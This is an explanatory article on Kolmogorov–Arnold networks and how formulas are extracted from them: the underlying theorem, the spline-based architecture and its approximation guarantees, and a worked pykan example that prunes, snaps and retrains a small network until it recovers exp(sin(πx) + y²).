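# Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the extraction of formulas from trained models

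## What formula extraction means, and the theorem that inspired the networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is an artificial neural network in which every connection has its own adjustable curve, a function of one variable, and every node adds up its inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed the design in *KAN* (April 2024) as an alternative to standard networks that would be more accurate on small scientific problems and easier for people to understand. It is named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, two Soviet mathematicians whose 1957 theorem inspired it.

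Much of the interest in KANs comes from the possibility of extracting formulas from them after training. Formula extraction means reading a short formula out of a trained network that predicts the same quantity the network does. For example, in special relativity, two velocities u and v along the same line, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). An ordinary network trained on enough examples of u, v and the combined velocity will predict the combined velocity well, but it leaves the researcher with many fitted weights instead of a formula. Formula extraction, if it works, recovers (u + v)/(1 + uv) from the trained network.

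### Symbolic regression, MLPs and the feed-forward block

Symbolic regression is the older way to get a formula from data. A program builds candidate formulas from a set of operations and functions (plus, times, sin, exp and so on), scores them for fit and brevity, and keeps varying the best ones. Many such programs use genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine formulas; others use neural networks or reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues object that these searches usually end in either the right formula or nothing useful, with no intermediate result for a person to inspect and repair. They also note that a search cannot return a function missing from its set. For example, it cannot return a Bessel function, one of the oscillating functions that describe a vibrating drumhead, unless the user included it. A KAN can approximate the Bessel function numerically, but its user also needs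 a list of known functions to identify it, which limits the advantage.

The standard network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), alternates between two steps. It multiplies its inputs by a matrix of learned weights, so that each node receives a weighted sum, and then applies the same fixed nonlinear function to every sum. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate virtually any function to any desired accuracy, given enough nodes. Cybenko (1989) proved a similar result for continuous functions. Neither result limits the number of nodes needed or helps anyone interpret the network, because everything an MLP has learned is in its weights, and a single weight means little on its own.

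MLPs are also used in language models, most of which are transformers. A transformer alternates attention layers, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) collects information from other tokens, with feed-forward blocks, usually MLPs, which process each token separately. Liu and colleagues point out that these blocks hold almost all of a transformer's parameters outside the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and are typically harder to interpret than the attention layers. This is why a method for fitting physics equations interested people who study language models.

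### The theorem

In 1900 David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems, the thirteenth of which concerned equations of the seventh degree. Algebraists had reduced the general equation to a form with only three free coefficients, so its solution is a function of three variables. Hilbert conjectured that nesting continuous functions of two variables could not produce this function. Kolmogorov showed in 1956 that continuous functions of three variables suffice to build any continuous function of more variables. The next year Arnold, his nineteen-year-old student, refuted the conjecture by showing that continuous functions of two variables suffice. Kolmogorov then showed that addition and continuous functions of one variable are enough.

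His theorem concerns any continuous function f of n variables, each between 0 and 1. For every such f there are continuous one-variable functions Φ_q and φ_{q,p} with

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_{q=1}^{2n+1} Φ_q( Σ_{p=1}^{n} φ_{q,p}(x_p) ).

The formula applies a separate inner function φ to each of the n inputs and adds the results. It does this 2n+1 times with different inner functions, applies an outer function Φ to each of the 2n+1 sums, and adds the outputs. For two variables, this takes ten inner functions and five outer ones. The inner functions depend only on n, so the same ten work for every continuous function of two variables, and only the outer functions depend on f.

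Neural-network papers often misstate the theorem, as Ismailov notes in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (2024), and KAN papers do too. Liu and colleagues, for example, introduce the formula for a smooth f, although f need only be continuous. An extended version in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) does not require even continuity. Because this version represents every function, the existence of such a representation does not by itself distinguish simple functions from complicated ones.

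Multiplication looks like an obvious counterexample, since it mixes two variables and is not addition. But

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

and the right-hand side needs only sums and one-variable functions. Add x and y to get the first sum. Add x and −y to get the second, where turning y into −y is a function of one variable. Apply t²/4 to the first sum and −t²/4 to the second, and add. With x = 3 and y = 5 the sums are 8 and −2, the outer functions turn them into 16 and −1, and the total is 15. Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, use a different identity, xy = exp(log x + log y), which needs a single outer function but works only for positive numbers. One function can thus have several quite different representations, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the representation as highly non-unique in general.

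These identities have the same form as Kolmogorov's formula, but they do not come from his construction. Their inner functions were chosen to suit multiplication and are very simple. Kolmogorov's inner functions must be the same for every continuous f, and this requirement makes them badly behaved.

### Why the theorem looked useless for learning

Drawn as a diagram, the formula resembles a network with two hidden layers. In 1987, Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that it could help explain why multilayer networks work. Girosi and Poggio rejected this suggestion in their 1989 paper *Representation Properties of Networks*, subtitled "Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant".

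*The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) gives a simplified version of the theorem that shows the problem. Suppose x = 0.314 and y = 0.592. Interleaving their digits gives 0.351942. A function of x spreads its digits out to 0.301040, a function of y spreads its digits out to 0.050902, and the sum is the interleaved number. That number contains both inputs, so one outer function can separate the digits again and return f(x, y), whatever f is. The representation is exact but of no use to a learner, because the outer function is erratic even where f is smooth. If y stays at 0.592 and x moves from 0.499 to 0.500, the interleaved number jumps from 0.459992 to 0.550902, and the outer function has to undo every such jump.

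Unlike Schmidt-Hieber's version, Kolmogorov's construction keeps the functions continuous. Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, compares it to the devil's staircase, a curve that climbs from bottom to top although it is flat almost everywhere. Kolmogorov repeatedly replaced each flat step with smaller steps to get a strictly increasing curve with a fractal graph. Like the digits above, the steps divide the input space into small boxes and give each box its own code number. The outer function then assigns to each code the value of f in that box.

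The code fails in the gaps between the boxes, which is why Kolmogorov used 2n+1 sets of boxes. He shifted the sets relative to one another so that each of a point's n coordinates can fall into the gaps of at most one set. At any point, therefore, at most n sets fail, leaving at least n+1 that work.

Poggio and Girosi gave two reasons why Kolmogorov's theorem does not help a network that learns. The first is that its inner functions are not smooth, and a network needs smooth functions to generalise from examples and tolerate noise. Rough functions also take more bits to store to a given accuracy, so a real machine would compute Kolmogorov's formula very inaccurately. The second is that a learning method needs units of a fixed form with adjustable parameters, whereas the form of Kolmogorov's outer functions depends on f. The outer functions also take at least as many bits to describe as f itself,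 so in Poggio and Girosi's view the theorem only moves the difficulty of learning f into learning those functions.

A better proof could not remove the roughness. Anatoli Vitushkin had already proved in 1954 that, for any number r, some functions of two variables with r continuous derivatives cannot be built by nesting sums and equally smooth one-variable functions. Later work determined how smooth the inner functions can be. According to the timeline in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), Fridman showed in 1967 that their steepness can stay below a fixed limit, and Actor and Knepley proved in 2019 that they cannot be continuously differentiable.

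Kůrková replied that computing with networks doesn't require exact equality. A fractal curve is the limit of a sequence of smooth curves, so one can stop partway and use a smooth curve instead. She met both objections by replacing every function in the formula with a smooth staircase made of S-shaped units with adjustable weights. She proved that the resulting network, which has two hidden layers, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Schmidt-Hieber agrees that the fractal shapes come from requiring an exact identity. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) takes this approach further, using inner and outer functions that all have two continuous derivatives.

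The networks in Kůrková's reply can be very large. By her estimate, the two hidden layers need nm(m+1) and m²(m+1)ⁿ units, where n is the number of inputs and m grows as the permitted error shrinks. With ten inputs and m = 10, that is 1,100 units in one layer and about 2.6 trillion in the other. She showed that smooth approximations exist, but not that any of them is small enough to train, let alone to read, and for functions in general the prospects are discouraging.

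### The 2024 answer

The idea of learning the curves is older than KANs. Igelnik and Parikh's "Kolmogorov spline network", published in 2003, replaced the theorem's fractal curves with smooth cubic ones. But most such work kept to two levels of functions and 2n+1 sums because the theorem has that form. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's one-variable functions may be impossible to learn in practice, but gave two reasons for optimism.

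One is that nobody has to keep to the theorem's shape. A KAN can have any number of levels and any number of sums at each. Their example is

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)),

which one can build in three rounds: square and add, take sines and add, then take the exponential. Every curve in it is smooth. With only two rounds, Liu and colleagues think, there may be no smooth version at all.

Their other argument is that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and have a sparse compositional structure, meaning that they consist of nested parts that each depend on only a few variables. They add that physicists usually care more about typical cases than worst cases.

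I think the argument about the world matters most, partly because Vitushkin's result holds for nesting of any depth, so extra levels help with some functions but cannot help with all of them. Liu and colleagues know of no deeper counterpart of the theorem, and their accuracy guarantee for KANs assumes that a smooth representation exists. Relativistic velocity addition has one, since (u + v)/(1 + uv) equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v), which takes one smooth curve for each input and one for the output. For a task such as predicting the next word of a text, they leave open whether a smooth representation exists and whether training would find it. KANs therefore use the form of the theorem without its guarantee, and how well they work has to be tested by experiment.

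### Four claims about readability

When someone calls a KAN interpretable, the word can cover four claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a person can look at the curves, which is true by construction. Each edge function, the curve learned on a single connection, can be plotted on a pair of axes, and a network with a dozen of them fits on a page. Looking is less certain to help when there are thousands of curves, or when training has packed several steps of a calculation into one. Liu and colleagues found that their trained KANs were usually smaller than the versions they had built by hand from the known formulas, and warned that such compression could make the networks harder to interpret.

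A stronger claim is that each curve is a familiar function, such as a sine, a logarithm or a square, apart from some shifting and stretching. The evidence for this is a close fit, but several different functions can fit closely over a limited range. For example, sin x and the cubic x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003 between −0.5 and 0.5, so slightly noisy data from that range is not enough to distinguish them.

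A still stronger claim is that the whole formula is the true law behind the data. For this to hold, every named function and constant must be right, the pieces must fit together correctly, and the formula must hold where there were no data. At x = 3, for example, the sine is about 0.14 and the cubic is −1.5. A correct formula need not look like the textbook version. The tanh expression for velocities is the same law as the fraction, so a fair test checks whether two formulas are equivalent.

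The last claim is that the formula describes how some other network works. For example, someone might train a KAN to imitate an MLP from a language model and read a formula off the KAN. Liu and colleagues distinguish passive interpretability research, which studies networks trained in the standard way, from active research, which designs networks to be readable, and they count KANs as active. By itself, a formula taken from a KAN describes only that KAN. Two networks can agree on every input and still work differently, as when one multiplies using squares and the other using logarithms. Showing that the formula also describes how the MLP works would require evidence about the MLP's internal steps, for instance from altering them and checking whether its output changes as the formula predicts.

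## How a Kolmogorov–Arnold network is built

Since the nodes of a KAN only add, everything the network learns is in the curves on its connections. Liu and colleagues arrange these curves in layers. A layer with three inputs and two outputs, for example, has six curves, one for each pair of an input and an output. To compute an output, the layer applies to each input the curve that links it to that output, and adds the results:

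x_{l+1,j} = Σ_i φ_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i}).

Here x_{l,i} is the value of node i at level l, and φ_{l,j,i} is the edge function that runs from that node to node j at the next level. The rule has the same form as multiplying a vector by a matrix, with functions in place of numbers. A KAN layer applies a function to an input where an MLP layer would multiply it by a weight such as 0.7.

A deep KAN feeds the outputs of each layer into the next. Its shape is the list of node counts at each level, so a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five nodes in the middle and one output, with two layers of curves between them. Kolmogorov's formula for n variables is a KAN of shape [n, 2n+1, 1].

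Liu and colleagues use exp(sin(πx) + y²) as their running example. A KAN of shape [2, 1, 1] can represent this function exactly. The edge from x computes sin(πx), the edge from y computes y², the middle node adds them, and the last edge applies the exponential. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the first two edges each give 1, the middle node adds them to get 2, and the output is e², or about 7.39. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, works on KANs too.

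### The curve on each connection

A computer cannot store an arbitrary curve, so each edge function needs a fixed form with adjustable numbers in it. Liu and colleagues use

φ(x) = w_b · silu(x) + w_s · Σ_i c_i B_i(x).

The first term is a multiple of the fixed curve silu(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)), which is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. The second term is a B-spline curve. Each B_i is a fixed bump, and the coefficient c_i sets its height. Training adjusts the coefficients and the two scale factors w_b and w_s.

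To make the bumps, one takes a range of x, say from −1 to 1, and cuts it into G intervals. The points where the intervals meet, together with the two ends, form the grid. The simplest bumps are blocks, each equal to 1 on one interval and 0 elsewhere. A rule called the Cox–de Boor recursion then builds smoother bumps from rougher ones:

B_{r,m}(x) = (x − τ_r)/(τ_{r+m} − τ_r) · B_{r,m−1}(x) + (τ_{r+m+1} − x)/(τ_{r+m+1} − τ_{r+1}) · B_{r+1,m−1}(x),

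where the τ are grid points and m is the degree. In words, it multiplies one bump by a rising ramp and its right-hand neighbour by a falling ramp, and adds the two. Applied once, it turns blocks into tents two intervals wide. Applied three times, it gives smooth bell shapes four intervals wide, made of cubic pieces. These are the usual choice for KANs, written k = 3. On an evenly spaced grid a cubic bump is 2/3 high at its centre, 1/6 high one grid point away, and zero from two grid points away. Covering the ends of the range takes k extra grid points on each side, which makes G + k bumps in all. With G = 5 and k = 3, each curve has eight coefficients.

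At any x, at most four cubic bumps are non-zero, so a training example changes a curve only near the value it passes through. Beyond the outermost grid point, all the bumps are zero and only the silu term remains, so the plot doesn't show how the function behaves there. A cubic spline can reproduce a straight line, a square or a cube exactly within its grid, but it can only approximate a sine or a logarithm. Even a perfectly trained [2, 1, 1] KAN therefore contains only a close approximation of a sine, and identifying it as "sin" is a separate step.

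The values at hidden nodes drift as the network trains, even if the inputs stay between −1 and 1, so Liu and colleagues update the grids during training to cover the new values. With G = 5, the grid points start at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If a node's values come to span −3 to 3, the points move to −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3, and a least-squares fit chooses new coefficients that keep the curve as close as possible to the old one. They first tried rescaling the values to a fixed range instead, which worked less well.

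At the start of training, w_s is 1 and the coefficients are small random numbers, typically with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the spline term is almost flat. The factor w_b is initialized randomly, like the weights of an MLP. A new KAN is therefore close to a network of scaled silu curves, and training then changes the shape of each curve.

Liu and colleagues found that the silu term speeds up training. They trained [2, 1, 1] KANs on the running example with a silu term, with a straight line in its place, and with neither. After ten steps, the first two had found the right curves and the third had not yet. They explain that each spline is locally a cubic polynomial and nesting cubics multiplies their degrees, so three layers give degree 27, and polynomials of high degree cause numerical problems. The extra term lets the network keep some low-degree parts.

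The silu term can also make a network harder to read. Liu and colleagues trained KANs with three or four layers on the same task, which needs only two. In the versions with a straight-line term, some of the spare edges passed their input on almost unchanged, so a reader can skip them. The silu versions could end up with a complicated structure even under a penalty that favours few active edges.

### Counting parameters and refining the grid

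A KAN has more parameters than an MLP of the same shape because each edge stores a curve instead of a single weight. An MLP with L layers of N nodes has about N²L weights, while a KAN of the same size has about N²L(G + k) coefficients. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact number of spline coefficients for any shape as (G + k) times the number of edges. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 edges, and a [2, 1, 1] KAN has 3. With cubic splines (k = 3) and G = 50, the first has 795 coefficients and the second has 159, whereas a [2, 5, 1] MLP has 15 weights and a few constants. Liu and colleagues argue that KANs usually need far fewer nodes than MLPs, but acknowledge that they are slower to train.

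Users can refine a trained KAN without starting again, using a method Liu and colleagues call grid extension. It takes a trained curve with, say, G = 5, lays a grid with G = 10 over the same range, and uses least squares to find the 13 new coefficients that best reproduce the old curve at the data points. It does this separately for every edge, and training then resumes with more coefficients to adjust. An MLP has no grid to refine, so researchers who want a larger one normally train it from scratch.

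Liu and colleagues showed the effect by training a [2, 5, 1] KAN on 1,000 samples of exp(sin(πx) + y²). They started with G = 3 and refined the grid every 200 steps until G reached 1,000. After each refinement except the last, the training error dropped sharply and then levelled off. The test error fell at first but later rose.

They conjecture that the best grid is the one at which the network has as many parameters as there are samples. Ignoring k, the 15 edges have 15G parameters, and 15G = 1,000 gives G ≈ 67. They observed the lowest test error at about G = 50. Counting all G + 3 coefficients per edge would give about 64, which is slightly closer. The reasoning is standard in statistics. When there are fewer parameters than samples, each curve has to compromise between neighbouring samples. When there are more, many different sets of curves can fit every sample exactly, and the data don't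 determine what those curves do between samples. Wiggles between samples reduce accuracy and also make a function such as a sine harder to recognise when extracting a formula.

By the same rule, the [2, 1, 1] KAN, with only 3 edges, should not reach its turning point until G ≈ 333. Liu and colleagues found that its test error did keep falling up to a larger grid size than the [2, 5, 1] network's, and reached a lower minimum. The network that is easiest to read is also the most accurate here, but only because its shape matches the function. Someone who has only data doesn't know that shape and has to find it, usually by pruning a larger network.

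A finer grid does not make up for an unsuitable network shape. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with no hidden nodes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Refining the grid from G = 3 to G = 10 cut its training loss from 0.15 to 0.034 but raised its test loss from 0.28 to 0.44. In a KAN with 100 hidden nodes, the same change cut the test loss from 0.20 to 0.092.

Starting with a fine grid isn't a good shortcut either. In another test, a KAN that began at G = 20 got stuck at a poor solution, while one trained for the same total number of steps at G = 3, 5, 10 and then 20 did not.

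### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues also proved how fast the error can shrink as the grid gets finer. Suppose that some KAN equals the function f exactly, and that every curve in it has k + 1 continuous derivatives. Then there is a constant C such that, for every G, a KAN of the same shape with splines of degree k on G intervals satisfies

‖f − KAN_G‖_{C^m} ≤ C · G^(−k−1+m), for any m from 0 to k.

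The left-hand side is the largest gap between f and the network over the input range, including gaps between their derivatives up to order m. With m = 0 and cubic splines, the bound is C/G⁴, so doubling the number of intervals divides it by 16. With m = 1, which also covers the slopes, doubling divides the bound by 8.

The proof replaces the exact curves with splines one layer at a time. Classical spline theory shows that the error in approximating a single smooth curve is at most a constant times G^(−k−1). Each replacement adds an error of that order, and the total error is the sum over the layers.

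The number of inputs, n, does not appear in the exponent. By contrast, methods that tabulate a function on a grid over all its inputs, with ten points per input, need 10ⁿ points, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. A KAN needs grids only for single variables. One of Liu and colleagues' test functions, exp((1/100) Σ sin²(πx_i/2)), has 100 inputs but can be represented by a [100, 1, 1] KAN with 101 edges.

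Part of the difficulty is in C. In the 2024 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues left its dependence on the number of inputs to future work. In the version published in 2025, they state that C depends on the network's width and depth, on k, and on the size of the edge functions and their derivatives. They take the width to be at least n, so C still depends indirectly on the number of inputs. The derivatives matter because steep edge functions magnify errors from earlier layers. In the running example, an error of 0.01 at the middle node when its value is 2 becomes an error of about 0.07 after the exponential.

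In practice the test error of the [2, 1, 1] KAN shrank roughly as G⁻³ instead of the predicted G⁻⁴. Liu and colleagues traced the slower rate to a few samples with much larger errors, probably near the edges of the range. When they used the median squared error instead of the mean, the rate came closer to G⁻⁴.

The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes a smooth representation of the given shape exists. To see what happens when none does, Liu and colleagues trained two KANs on exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))). A [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN, whose depth matches the formula, learned smooth curves. A [4, 9, 1] KAN, which has the two layers and 2n + 1 middle nodes of Kolmogorov's theorem, learned wildly oscillating curves on some edges, had a higher error, and began to overfit on fine grids. Such curves may therefore mean that the network is too shallow, not that the function is complicated.

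For functions in general, no shape will do. Ni and colleagues considered all functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to order n are at most 1 in size, and proved that a spline KAN of any depth needs at least

c · (ε₀/ε)^(d/(4n))

coefficients to approximate every one of them to within ε, where c and ε₀ do not depend on d. With n = 2 and ε a tenth of ε₀, going from 8 inputs to 80 multiplies this minimum by a billion. The proof fills the input space with small separate bumps, N along each axis and so Nᵈ in all, each of which can be present or absent. A network that approximates every function in the class must be able to produce every pattern of bumps, and the number of parameters limits how many points a network can control in this way.

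The result covers KANs without the silu term. It is consistent with Liu and colleagues, who had acknowledged that no method escapes the curse of dimensionality for such broad classes of functions. It shows that the good rate comes from the structure of the function being learned. Ni and colleagues add that MLPs whose connections match that structure can also achieve rates that don't worsen with the number of inputs.

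### Which KANs can approximate everything

The theorem applies only to functions that already have a smooth KAN representation, so it also leaves open whether KANs, like MLPs, can approximate every continuous function. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (Ismailov, 2026) answers this question for deep KANs in which every edge function is either a straight line or one fixed continuous function σ. These networks can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region if and only if σ is not a straight line. With exactly two hidden layers, the condition is that σ is not a polynomial.

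The proof has two cases. If σ is not a polynomial, these KANs can reproduce any MLP with one hidden layer and nonlinear function σ, so the classical theorems about MLPs apply. If σ is a polynomial, repeatedly taking differences between shifted copies of it eventually leaves a quadratic. With σ(t) = t³, for example, (t + 1)³ − t³ = 3t² + 3t + 1, and subtracting 3t + 1 and dividing by 3 leaves t². Squares give products, through fg = ((f + g)² − f² − g²)/2. Products and sums give every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on such a region.

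Splines include both straight lines and nonlinear curves, so the KANs of 2024 can approximate any continuous function by adding nodes and layers, even with a fixed grid and degree. This complicates formula extraction, because a large enough KAN can approximate any such function using only lines and squares. A network full of recognisable curves may therefore represent a long polynomial approximation and not the law behind the data.

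### Multiplication and division

Products are common in scientific formulas, and a trained KAN can build them from sums and curves. When Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN on xy, pruning reduced it to [2, 2, 1], and the remaining curves were lines and squares. The pruned network uses the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). One middle node adds x and y, and the next edge squares the sum. The other middle node adds x² and y², and the next edge changes the sign.

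For x/y with positive inputs, pruning left a [2, 1, 1] KAN that computes exp(log x − log y). This route is shorter but, like the logarithmic identity for products, works only for positive numbers. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up paper, avoids this restriction for products by adding a constant c large enough to make x + c and y + c positive, which gives xy = exp(log(x + c) + log(y + c)) − c(x + y) − c². This formula is longer, and the network needs a second path to carry the correction.

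Even the short version with squares is hard to spot. The trained network for xy had two addition nodes, and *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that it is far from obvious from the diagram that they together perform a multiplication. The problem is worse when a formula contains several multiplications. Liu and colleagues needed five layers to build relativistic velocity addition by hand from its usual fraction, two for each of the two multiplications and one for the reciprocal.

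*KAN 2.0* addresses this by adding nodes that multiply. In the extended network, MultKAN, each layer of curves first produces sums as before. Some sums pass unchanged to the next level, as in ordinary addition nodes. The others go in pairs to multiplication nodes, which output the product of each pair. Multiplication nodes have no adjustable parameters, so training and pruning work as before. A MultKAN trained on xy used one multiplication node, and all its curves were straight lines, so a reader can see the multiplication directly instead of having to infer it from squares.

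*KAN 2.0* also describes a program that does the reverse, turning a written formula into a network. The program parses the formula into a tree of operations and rearranges the tree into layers, adding edges that copy their input where a branch is too short. It succeeded on all 120 equations in a standard collection taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. A textbook formula will therefore normally have a KAN that expresses it exactly, provided that multiplication nodes are allowed. It is hard, however, to get training to arrive at that network from data.

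### Other kinds of curve

The layer rule does not require B-splines. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* treats the choice of basis, the set of fixed functions from which each curve is built, as a central design decision and lists dozens of variants. Many are designed for speed, but the basis also influences the shape of each curve and therefore the formula a person reads from it.

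*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks are Radial Basis Function Networks* (2024) replaces cubic B-splines with Gaussian bumps, which are faster to compute and almost the same shape. According to *KANLib* (2026), the two are nearly equivalent only if the grid points are evenly spaced, so a grid with more points where the data are dense can give different curves with splines and with Gaussians. Unlike B-splines, Chebyshev polynomials extend over the whole input range, so data at one end of a curve can change its shape at the other. Rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials, can follow a curve like 1/x close to zero, where polynomial pieces need a very fine grid.

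The influence of the basis is clearest at jumps in the function. *Geometry-Constrained Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares several bases on steps and staircases, with the same number of parameters for each, and finds visibly different fits. Smooth bases can spread a jump over many coefficients and produce ripples beside it. Someone looking for a formula might mistake these ripples, which come from the basis, for a sine wave in the data. Refitting the data with a second basis is a simple check, since a real oscillation should still appear.

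*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that accurate predictions do not ensure that a KAN's individual curves have simple symbolic approximations. This is true whichever basis the KAN uses. Training rewards a KAN for getting the sum of its curves right, and many sets of curves that don't match familiar functions can have nearly the same sum.

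## From trained network to formula, step by step

Ordinary training does not steer a KAN towards few curves or recognisable ones. Liu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours sparse networks, delete unneeded nodes, and then try to match the remaining curves to known functions. The user supplies a table of inputs and outputs and gets back a formula, but has to make several choices along the way.

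Their worked example is again exp(sin(πx) + y²), this time for a hypothetical user who has 1,000 samples, with x and y between −1 and 1, but doesn't know the formula. *Hello, KAN!*, the introductory tutorial for Liu and colleagues' software, pykan, runs the whole procedure on this function and prints the error after each stage. It starts with a [2, 5, 1] KAN with cubic splines and G = 5. The user doesn't yet know that only three of the network's 15 curves are needed.

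### Penalising curves during training

To make an MLP sparse, researchers often add a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which drives many of them towards zero. Liu and colleagues adapt the idea to KANs by penalising the size of each curve, which they define as its average distance from zero over the samples:

|φ|₁ = (1/N) Σ_s |φ(x^(s))|.

Here N is the number of samples and x^(s) is the value that enters the edge on sample s. A curve that outputs 0.2, −0.4, 0 and 0.6 on four samples has size 0.3. The size of a layer, |Φ|₁, is the sum of the sizes of its curves.

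A penalty on size alone did not make their networks sparse enough. They added a second penalty, the entropy of each layer:

S(Φ) = −Σ_{i,j} (|φ_{i,j}|₁ / |Φ|₁) · log(|φ_{i,j}|₁ / |Φ|₁).

Each fraction is one curve's share of the layer's total size. If a single curve accounts for all of it, the entropy is 0. If ten curves have equal shares, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3. Training then minimises

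ℓ_total = ℓ_pred + λ ( μ₁ Σ_l |Φ_l|₁ + μ₂ Σ_l S(Φ_l) ),

where ℓ_pred is the prediction error, λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and μ₁ and μ₂ set the balance between them.

Size alone is a poor guide to simplicity. If all the curves in the first layer shrink to a tenth of their height and the curves in the next layer become ten times narrower to compensate, the first layer's size falls by 90%, but the output is the same and the network is no simpler. The entropy does not change, because each curve's share of its layer's size stays the same. If two middle nodes both compute sin(πx) + y² and each supplies half of the exponential, the last layer has the same total size as it would with one node, but its entropy is log 2 (about 0.69) instead of 0. Liu and colleagues got many duplicate curves when they trained without the entropy term.

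The user has to choose λ, and a larger value makes the network sparser. Liu and colleagues often use 0.01 or 0.001, with μ₁ = μ₂ = 1, while the tutorial uses 0.01 and gives the entropy ten times its normal weight. If the grid is very coarse, no single curve is flexible enough, and the network tends to combine several curves where one should be enough. Even with good settings, a random starting point can leave more nodes than the function needs, so it makes sense to train several times.

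After 20 steps with the penalty, the tutorial's network has a root-mean-square error of 0.157 on outputs that range from 0.37 to 7.39. This is a poor fit for such a simple function, but at this stage the network only has to be accurate enough to show which nodes it relies on.

### Deleting nodes

The user can now look at a drawing of the network. The opacity of each curve is proportional to tanh(3|φ|₁), so a curve of size 1 looks solid and one of size 0.01 is almost invisible. Four of the five middle nodes appear useless.

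Pruning turns this impression into a rule. For node i at level l, the software finds the largest curve coming in and the largest curve going out:

I = max_k |φ_{l−1,i,k}|₁ and O = max_j |φ_{l,j,i}|₁.

It keeps the node only if I and O both exceed a threshold, which is 0.01 unless the user changes it. For example, it deletes a node with large incoming curves if all its outgoing curves have size 0.004, since almost nothing the node computes reaches the output. Users can also list the nodes to keep, or remove a single edge by hand. In the tutorial, automatic pruning leaves one middle node, which makes the network a [2, 1, 1] KAN with three curves. Another 50 training steps without the penalty reduce the error from 0.157 to 0.0047.

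The rule works here, but average distance from zero is a questionable measure of importance. A curve that outputs 5 for every input has size 5 but carries no information about its input. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) finds that pruning by magnitude becomes unreliable when the input coordinates shift. It instead scores nodes with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors.

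*KAN 2.0* also points out that a curve's size doesn't show how much it affects the output, because a later curve may flatten out everything that passes through it. The paper therefore replaces size with a score computed backwards from the outputs, each of which has score 1. An edge gets the score of the node it feeds, multiplied by the standard deviation of the edge's output and divided by the standard deviation of the node's value. A node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. On the function (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², in which all four inputs matter equally, the old measure ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂, while the new score was the same for all four. The score also allows the software to prune inputs, which helps when a dataset has a hundred variables and only a few matter.

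### Naming the curves

Pruning leaves a small network of splines. For each spline, the software records the edge's input and output values. It then looks for a named function that reproduces these pairs, a step called snapping.

A plain comparison with sin or exp would rarely succeed, because the network can distribute shifts and scales among its curves in many ways. The first edge might have learned 0.3 sin(πx) + 2, for example, with the last edge undoing the factor and the shift. Liu and colleagues therefore fit

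y ≈ c · f(ax + b) + d

for each candidate f in the function library. The constants a and b sit inside f, so the software finds them by trying a grid of values, from −10 to 10 by default. For each pair, it computes f(ax + b) on all the samples, and ordinary linear regression then gives the best c and d at once. It repeats the search on finer grids around the best pair. The default range is a choice too, since a curve such as sin(20x) needs a = 20, which lies outside it.

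The software ranks the candidates by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the fitted value and ȳ is the average of y. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and an R² of 0 means that the fit is no better than a constant. *kan package*, the reference page for pykan's commands, shows such a ranking for the edge from x in the running example. The sine has an R² of 0.9994, followed by a Gaussian at 0.920, tanh at 0.861 and two similar S-shaped curves. There is no doubt about the winner here.

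Users can let the software accept the top candidate for every edge, or choose the functions by hand. The tutorial uses the automatic mode with a library of ten functions: x, x², x³, x⁴, exp, log, sqrt, tanh, sin and abs. The software picks sin, x² and exp, with R² values of 0.99999, 0.9999997 and 0.999999.

In the manual mode, the user can overrule the ranking. In *Example 6 PDE interpretation*, another pykan tutorial, the user sets four edges to straight lines although their R² is only about 0.84. The software prints a warning and continues. The risk is limited because each assigned function is a hypothesis at this stage, and further training will test it.

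### Retraining, and what a near-zero error shows

Once a named function has replaced each spline, only the constants a, b, c and d of each edge are left to adjust. The toy network has twelve of these constants, and several have overlapping effects. For example, shifting the input of an exponential by b has the same effect as multiplying its output by e^b. Only seven combinations of the twelve constants affect the function.

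The tutorial trains these constants for 50 more steps, and the error falls from 0.0047 to 0.0000000002. On separate test samples it is about half that. The software then writes the three functions inside one another, simplifies the result with an algebra program, and prints

1.0 · e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)),

which is the correct formula, with π rounded to two decimals.

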